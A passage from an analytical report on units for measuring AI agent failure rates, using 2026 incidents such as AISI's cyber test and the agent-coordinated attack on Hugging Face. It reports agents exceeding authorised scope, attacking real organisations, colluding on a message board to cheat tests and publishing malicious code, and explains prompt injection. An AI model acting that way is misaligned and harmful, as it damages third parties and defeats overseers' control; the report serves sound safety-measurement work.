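None of the hazard rates above can be used as the harmful failure rate p, because they measure task failure rather than harm. An agent can give up on a bug fix without harming anyone, or complete its task by doing something nobody authorised. In the incidents of 2026, the agents were mostly trying to finish the tasks their testers had set, so greater persistence could lower an agent's rate of task failure while raising its rate of harm.

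The same pattern over time may hold for harms that begin with a misunderstanding, since a misunderstanding can stay in the agent's history much as a wrong total does. Harm from persistence probably follows a different pattern, because an agent may be most likely to exceed its limits late in a run, after the permitted methods have failed. To find out, an operator would have to record where in the session each harmful action occurred.

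### One attempt or a hundred

For attacks, failures can also be counted per attempt. In a prompt injection, someone hides hostile instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email. A developer can use a system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, to report how often such attacks succeed. A rate for single attempts isn't enough, because an attacker can try again. The table shows three invented agents, each with a 5% chance that a single attack attempt succeeds. A setting is one combination of a task and a place to hide the instructions.

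| How success varies | After 1 attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every attempt has an independent 5% chance | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| One setting in ten gives each attempt a 50% chance, and the others give none | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| One setting in twenty always lets the attack through, and the others never do | 5% | 5% | 5% |

An attacker with a hundred tries would almost always succeed against the first agent, but only in one setting in twenty against the third. Zhao draws the same distinction with repeated runs, since the average over single attempts doesn't show whether repeated attempts share an outcome. Developers therefore have to measure success after repeated attempts and can't calculate it from the single-attempt rate. Assuming that attempts are independent doesn't even give an upper limit, since a human attacker can learn from each failure and change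 the wording.

Tool calls are a poor denominator for these attacks. Most calls read nothing hostile, so a rate per call would mainly reflect how rarely attackers targeted the agent. The natural denominator is the number of pieces of hostile material the agent reads, but an operator knows that number only in a test.

### 122 runs at the AI Security Institute

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says agents in a cybersecurity test had acted against real people and organisations. The test compared two cyber ranges, simulated networks for an agent to break into. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to prevent misuse.

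AISI made 122 runs with seven models. A run is one attempt by an agent at the challenge, roughly equivalent to a session. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. The breakdown by model is derived from its published counts.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share of runs | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
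| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

The overall figure of 8% depends on the mix of models. If AISI had used only Mythos 5, the figure would have been 21%.

Calculating a rate per action requires the total number of actions the agents took, which AISI's post doesn't include. The closest available figure is in a secondary account, Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, which reports that the 122 runs contained 212,840 messages. That is about 1,745 messages per run and one unsanctioned action per 11,200 messages. Not every message is a tool call, and if about half were tool results or other replies to the agent, as is common in such logs, the rate would be closer to one in 5,600 actions.

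The same test can be correctly reported as "8% of runs" or "one in 11,200 messages", and customers could form opposite opinions of it depending on which figure they read. If the 19 actions had fallen on messages independently, and all runs had been equally long, about 18 runs would have contained at least one. Only 10 did, with an average of 1.9 actions each, so the actions were somewhat clustered. Differences in run length would account for some of this clustering. The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours, according to a timeline that Willison describes.

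The average of 1.9 actions per run may also hide large differences between runs. Each of the nine affected Mythos 5 runs contained at least one of the 17 actions, so no run can have contained more than nine. If one run contained nine and the other eight contained one each, the average per run, weighted by actions, would be about 5.2. An estimate of the failure rate per action would then be about as uncertain as one based on three independent failures.

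The 19 "actions" are also not single tool calls. OpenAI (2026) describes the two that GPT-5.6 Sol took, and the first includes several workarounds and the registration of accounts with outside companies. In one of the Mythos 5 runs, according to Chaos Labs, the agent created 145 code repositories, 33 software releases and eight other items on GitHub. Counting each of these items as an unsanctioned action would raise the rate per message about tenfold. The figure of one in 11,200 divides groups of actions by single messages, so it understates the rate of unsanctioned actions.

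The 10 runs aren't independent either. An agent in one run left an account publicly accessible, and agents in other runs found and used it. One of them was GPT-5.6 Sol, so its only affected run depended partly on what Mythos 5 had done earlier. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the permitted scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks may make models more likely to break rules, though some agents broke them even with correct instructions. AISI describes the 19 cases as a few connected behaviours rather than separate incidents.

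Even if the runs had been independent, the statistical uncertainty around 8% would extend from about 4% to 15%. The links between runs widen that range, but the published counts aren't enough to calculate by how much.

AISI found no real-world harm from these failures, so the rate of harmful failures in this test was zero out of 122 runs. If the runs were independent, the rule of three would put the upper limit on that rate at about 2.5%. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI warns that in several cases only human vigilance kept the agents from succeeding. The zero therefore depends partly on the care and luck of people outside the test, as well as on the agents' behaviour, which the 8% measures.

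Neither figure is an estimate for a product in ordinary use. Willison found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given the internet access and the missing filters. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts. Applying one in 11,200 to Copilot's 774.7 million tool calls would give a meaningless prediction of about 69,000 unsanctioned actions in a week, because almost none of those calls came from an unfiltered agent with instructions to break into a network.

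### 700 agents and one attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity challenges, broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) reports that between 7 and 13 July about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat in the test. This cooperation led to the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined.

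The 1,200 agents are only those on the message board. According to *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), OpenAI's evaluations launched tens of thousands of agents that month. Of the agents on the board, 58% took part in the attack. These participants would be 3.5% of all agents if the total were 20,000, and 0.8% if it were 90,000.

The 58% measures how agents behaved after contact with others who were already cheating, while the lower share measures how much of the whole test the attack involved. Greenblatt's counts cover seven days, but Redwood Research's web version of the report gives the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July, which is 18 days. Calculating a rate requires counting the attackers and the agents launched over the same period.

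Counting the incident as 700 independent failures would be wrong with any denominator. The agents shared a message board, had overlapping goals and ran in a test environment with the same weaknesses. Without the board, most of the 700 would probably never have learned of the attack. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* traces the start of the incident to agents with an impossible task, which looked for a way to cheat and noticed agents in other sandboxes. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) objects that the claim that the agents "acted independently" obscures this shared infrastructure and the repeated runs.

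With a correlation of 0.1 between them, 1,200 agents provide about as much statistical information as 10 independent agents. With a correlation of 0.5, they provide as much as two. These correlations are guesses, but the true one is unlikely to be small when agents recruit each other. The incident therefore gives almost no basis for estimating how often a new group of agents would start such an attack in another test, because for that purpose OpenAI's evaluation is close to a single trial with a bad outcome.

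But counting the incident as one failure leaves out most of what happened. Suppose that 700 of 1,200 wedding guests fall ill after eating the same dish. The caterer made one mistake, and replacing the dish would have prevented every case, but the local hospital still has 700 patients. Investigators can also learn from the 500 guests who stayed well, who may have eaten less or been more resistant.

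About 500 agents used the message board without joining the attack. Each agent that joined had its own chance to refuse, even if the others influenced its decision. A model whose agents joined half as often would have produced a smaller attack from the same cause. Counting the attack as one failure would hide that improvement, and would also treat an attack by two agents the same as one by 700.

The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, or about 58 for each agent on the board, according to *AI Safety* (2026). Hugging Face, the victim, reconstructed more than 17,000 logged events, or about 24 for each participating agent, though *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) describes the total as preliminary. Neither total measures the number of harmful actions, because a message may be harmless and one command can produce several log entries.

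For this kind of failure, researchers can treat a group of agents as one trial and run the group many times. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* uses this approach to study the first step of the incident. Each run contains 70 agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5, in separate containers on an offline network, and some versions use 100. Researchers can use such experiments to estimate both the share of groups in which a collective failure starts and the share of agents that join once it has started. Ten runs of 70 agents provide ten trials for the first rate, however many of the 700 agents misbehave.

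### Other disclosures with a denominator

Anthropic reviewed its own tests after the Hugging Face incident and published its findings on 30 July 2026. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the company examined 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents, comprising six runs, in which its models had compromised real organisations' systems. That is one run in 23,501, or one incident per 47,002 runs. In one incident, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, so counting affected systems would give a much higher rate than counting incidents.

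The denominator is less exact than it looks, because *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* describes the 141,006 as runs that could potentially have reached the internet. An agent without a working connection had no opportunity to attack a real organisation, so including its run would make the rate too low. In all three incidents, a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the internet open, despite instructions that there was no access. If only 10,000 of the runs had been online, the rate would have been one in 1,667.

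OpenAI's disclosure of 4 August covers its share of the AISI test and a separate incident at Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI. At Irregular, the name of a fictional target happened to match a real web address, and a model exploited the real site. OpenAI doesn't say how many runs these tests included, so we can't calculate a failure rate per run from the incident.

| Test | Numerator | Denominator | Rate |
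|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | 10 runs with an unsanctioned action | 122 runs | 1 in 12 |
| Anthropic's review | 6 runs that compromised real systems | 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,501 |
| Hugging Face attack, agents on the board | About 700 agents | About 1,200 agents | 58% |
| Hugging Face attack, all agents | About 700 agents | Tens of thousands of agents | Roughly 1% to 4% |
| Irregular, OpenAI models | 1 real website exploited | Not published | – |

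The rate in AISI's test is about 1,900 times the rate in Anthropic's review. Very little of this gap can be attributed to differences between the models, since Mythos 5 appears in both. AISI counted any unsanctioned action on the live internet, including unsuccessful attempts, while Anthropic counted only runs that compromised a real system. AISI's count might be close to zero by that narrower standard. AISI also deliberately gave every agent internet access, and its test included a difficult range that some agents believed they couldn't solve by permitted means.

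Incidents in different rows may share causes. Irregular told OpenAI about related incidents involving other laboratories' models in the same test environment. If two companies each report an incident caused by the same faulty setup, adding their numerators would count that fault twice.

All of these denominators cover evaluations. Agents also act during training, when a developer may run them in large numbers, and the published counts don't show how often similar behaviour occurs there. METR has called for outside investigators to have enough access to find out. The Decoder reports that this would include running classifiers over training data.

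## One product's exposure computed in four units

The published counts for GitHub Copilot are detailed enough to express one safety target in several units. Suppose, using an invented number, that GitHub would tolerate ten serious harms a year, such as a wiped customer database, among the users whose week of activity Liu and colleagues analysed.

Multiplying the week's 13.5 million sessions by 52 gives 702 million a year. Ten harms in 702 million sessions is a rate of about 1.4 per 100 million. The same two steps give the rates for turns and tool calls. The Copilot data don't show what each tool call did, so the count of irreversible actions uses the 0.8% rate that Anthropic estimated for its own API customers. Applying that rate to 40.3 billion tool calls gives 322 million irreversible actions a year.

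| Unit | One week | 52 weeks | Highest acceptable rate | Needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session | 13.5 million | 702 million | 1.4 in 100 million | 211 million |
| Turn | 95.1 million | 4.95 billion | 2.0 in a billion | 1.5 billion |
| Tool call | 774.7 million | 40.3 billion | 2.5 in 10 billion | 12.1 billion |
| Irreversible action (0.8% of tool calls) | 6.2 million | 322 million | 3.1 in 100 million | 97 million |

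All four rates allow the same ten harms, although the rate per tool call looks 57 times as strict as the rate per session. Copilot's limit of one failure in 70 million sessions is far stricter than the invented company's one in 200,000, because Copilot has 351 times as many sessions.

### The burden of proof

The last column of the table comes from the rule of three. If E is a year's exposure in any unit, the target is 10/E, and the number of failure-free trials needed is 3 ÷ (10/E), or 0.3E. The agent must therefore complete 0.3 of a year's exposure without a failure, about 110 days of normal use, whichever unit the operator picks.

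The number of tolerated harms matters much more. The test would take 11 days without a failure if GitHub tolerated a hundred harms a year, and three years if it tolerated only one. Lowering the confidence level from 95% to 90% would shorten the Copilot test only slightly, from 0.3 of a year to 0.23. Similarly, in *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for evaluating policies trained by reinforcement learning, about 45 failure-free trials support a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence, whereas the rule of three, which gives 95% confidence, would require 60.

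Even a fairly safe agent would probably fail such a test. If its true rate were five harms a year, half the limit, it would have only a 22% chance of getting through 110 days without one. To have a 90% chance, it would need a true rate of about one harm every three years. A test that allows one failure is easier to pass but takes 0.47 of a year. All these figures assume that harms occur independently.

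### When a narrower unit helps

Counting irreversible actions instead of tool calls cuts the number of trials from 12.1 billion to 97 million. But only one call in 125 is irreversible, so an operator that tests its agent on ordinary jobs would still have to run all 12.1 billion calls to collect 97 million irreversible actions. The smaller count reduces the amount of testing only if testers can skip the other calls, for example by restoring a saved session to the moment before a risky command and letting the agent choose what to do next.

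Narrowing the unit further can make testing feasible. If all ten harms come from one irreversible action in a hundred, say commands run against live databases, the yearly exposure is 3.2 million and about 970,000 clean trials are enough. This works only if the operator has found the right category, because a million clean database commands provide no evidence about whether an agent will email confidential files to a stranger.

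The restored sessions also have to resemble real ones. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses tests of dangerous tasks that an agent can complete only by passing several milestones in order. Testers start the agent from a prepared state before each milestone and record whether it passes. A clean record here means that the agent never passed.

If a failed attempt sends the agent back to the beginning, it must pass every milestone in a row to cause harm, so the milestones' probabilities multiply. Suppose a harm in Copilot required four milestones and each session allowed one attempt. Each milestone could then have a probability of 1.1% without the probability of the whole sequence exceeding 1.4 in 100 million. By the formula that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues derive, 69 clean trials of each milestone would be enough, or 276 in total, instead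 of 211 million sessions.

Such a large reduction deserves suspicion. It depends on the transport assumption, that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in deployment than in the test, whatever happened earlier in the session. The test doesn't check this. If a single misunderstanding causes the agent to pass all four milestones, a 1.1% chance of passing each one means a 1.1% chance of harm per session, or 7.7 million harms a year instead of ten.

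The result also depends on how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails. In one of the paper's examples, testers run ten clean trials at each of four milestones and want the chance of completing the task to be at most 1%. The trials support that limit for at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. A coding agent usually keeps much of its progress because its files remain after a failed command. If one wrong command can delete a database, there is only one milestone, so there are no separate milestone probabilities to multiply.

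### Changing the inputs

The annual estimate is based on one week of sampled data from the United States. The next table shows how the limits change with the inputs. Each entry is the amount of exposure in which one harm is acceptable.

| Assumption | Sessions | Turns | Tool calls | Irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 70 million | 495 million | 4.0 billion | 32 million |
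| The sample is a tenth of all use | 702 million | 4.9 billion | 40 billion | 322 million |
| The average week is 20% quieter | 56 million | 396 million | 3.2 billion | 26 million |
| Twice as many tool calls per session | 70 million | 495 million | 8.1 billion | 64 million |
| 4% of tool calls are irreversible | 70 million | 495 million | 4.0 billion | 161 million |
| 0.16% of tool calls are irreversible | 70 million | 495 million | 4.0 billion | 6.4 million |

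The unknown sampling fraction could have the largest effect on sessions, turns and tool calls. A fraction as low as 1% is hard to believe if GitHub sampled by user, because the 3.2 million users would then represent 320 million in the United States alone. But even a complete American sample would leave out the rest of the world. The fraction also affects how long an operator must wait for evidence. An operator that checks only a tenth of its traffic for harms will see one a year when ten occur, and it needs three years without seeing a harm instead of 110 days.

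Seasonal use probably matters less. If traffic halved for four holiday weeks, the year would have 675 million sessions, only 4% fewer. Other work can be far more seasonal. Anthropic (2026) found that tax-related requests to Claude were eight times as common on 14 April as on an average day in May. Anthropic has replaced its seven-day samples with continuous ones.

The sampled week was also unusual because it began on 1 June 2026, the day Copilot switched to charging by the amount of text processed, as GitHub (2026) had announced. Users on monthly plans started the week with a full allowance of credits, and business customers got extra credits until August. GitHub had also promised to loosen earlier usage limits after the switch. These changes could have made the first week busier than later ones, while worry about the new bills could have made it quieter.

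Growth is another reason to doubt the multiplication by 52. GitHub's chief operating officer projected the year's commits from a single week in the same way, but he added, in the statement Willison quotes, that growth wouldn't stay linear. If Copilot's use doubles steadily over a year, the 52 weeks after the sample will have 44% more sessions than the estimate. For the calendar year 2026, the error would be only about 7%, because the sample is from early June, near the middle of the year.

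Growth in fan-out lowers the limit per tool call but not the limit per session. In *TraceLab* (2026), Claude Code and Codex sessions average more than nine requests, with about 11 tool calls per request. If Copilot's sessions grew to that size, about 100 tool calls each, the same 702 million sessions would contain 70 billion calls, and the limit per call would fall from 2.5 to 1.4 in 10 billion.

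Products with similar session counts can also differ widely in model calls. The Microsoft 365 applications that Arya and colleagues studied had 13.9 million sessions, slightly more than Copilot, but only 121 million model calls, compared with Copilot's 761 million.

An irreversible share of 4% looks less likely than one of 0.16%. Terminal commands make up 17% of Copilot's tool calls. If they were the only source of irreversible actions, nearly a quarter of them would have to be irreversible to reach 4%, but only about one in a hundred to reach 0.16%. Customised tools, which make up a few per cent of calls, could add more. A share of 4% seems more plausible for the cloud agent in Richards and colleagues' dataset, because shell commands and GitHub operations together make up about two-fifths of its calls. Even there, many of the shell commands only read files or run tests.

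### When sessions double in length

The number of failures a fixed per-session target permits in a year depends on how many sessions there are and how many failures a bad session contains. Doubling the length of sessions therefore does not necessarily make the target twice as lenient, even though the agent does twice as much in each session. The table keeps the target at 1.4 bad sessions in 100 million and doubles the number of tool calls per session.

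| Case | Sessions a year | Tool calls a year | Failures permitted | Limit per 10 billion tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original length, one failure per bad session | 702 million | 40 billion | 10 | 2.5 |
| Double length, same number of sessions | 702 million | 81 billion | 10 | 1.2 |
| Double length, half as many sessions | 351 million | 40 billion | 5 | 1.2 |
| Double length, twice as many sessions | 1.4 billion | 161 billion | 20 | 1.2 |
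| Double length, same number of sessions, two failures per bad session | 702 million | 81 billion | 20 | 2.5 |

The number of permitted failures doubles in two of these cases. In the first, customers start twice as many sessions, so total use quadruples. In the second, the number of sessions stays the same but failures cluster, two to each bad session, so the limit per tool call does not change.

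As long as each bad session contains one failure, doubling the tool calls per session makes a fixed per-session target stricter for each call. The allowed failure rate per call halves from 2.5 to 1.2 in 10 billion. An agent whose failure rate per call didn't improve would cause 20 harms in the same 702 million sessions and miss the target. It would still meet a fixed per-call target, even though harms had doubled.

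The rate per call might not stay constant. Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Better models may make fewer mistakes, but people who intervene less may also catch fewer of them.

### Which unit for which harm

The narrow unit for destructive commands is already available in at least one product. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a classifier that checks each tool call and is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. An operator could use such a classifier to count risky calls, both allowed and blocked, but would still need to check a sample of the calls it labeled safe.

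A bad merged change often can't be attributed to one session. Sohail and colleagues treat all of Copilot's work on an issue as one pull-request lifecycle, which may include several sessions and rounds of human feedback. The merged pull request is a better unit than the session, but the Copilot telemetry doesn't include a count of pull requests, so the ten harms can't be converted into a rate per merged pull request.

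When a session contains hidden hostile instructions, the number of attempts matters as well as the number of sessions. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares safety results from several developers, one of which counts repeated runs of a single task, while another counts tasks with 30 attempts each. Neither count should be treated as a number of independent trials. A reported 0% without a denominator may not mean zero events, according to the paper.

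A fault shared by many agents can exhaust the yearly allowance in minutes. The most-used model in the Copilot sample handled 23.7% of all model calls, so a faulty update to it could affect millions of sessions at once. For such a fault, the natural trial is the release of a new model or version of the agent's software. Few releases happen in a year. The sample included 27 models, and even that many releases without a fault would only put the chance of a bad release below about 11%. An operator can get more protection by giving each release to a small share of users first.

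| Harm | Unit of exposure | Why it fits | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single destructive command | Irreversible or destructive tool call that the software carried out | One call can do all the damage | Risky calls that a safeguard blocked |
| A bad merged change | Merged pull request | The flaw reaches users through the merge | Pull requests opened, and sessions for each |
| A session turned hostile | Session that read material an outsider could have written | One hidden instruction can affect every later call | Attack attempts in each session, where known |
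| A fault shared by many agents | Release of a model or of the agent's software | All the failures have one cause | Sessions reached before someone stopped the release |
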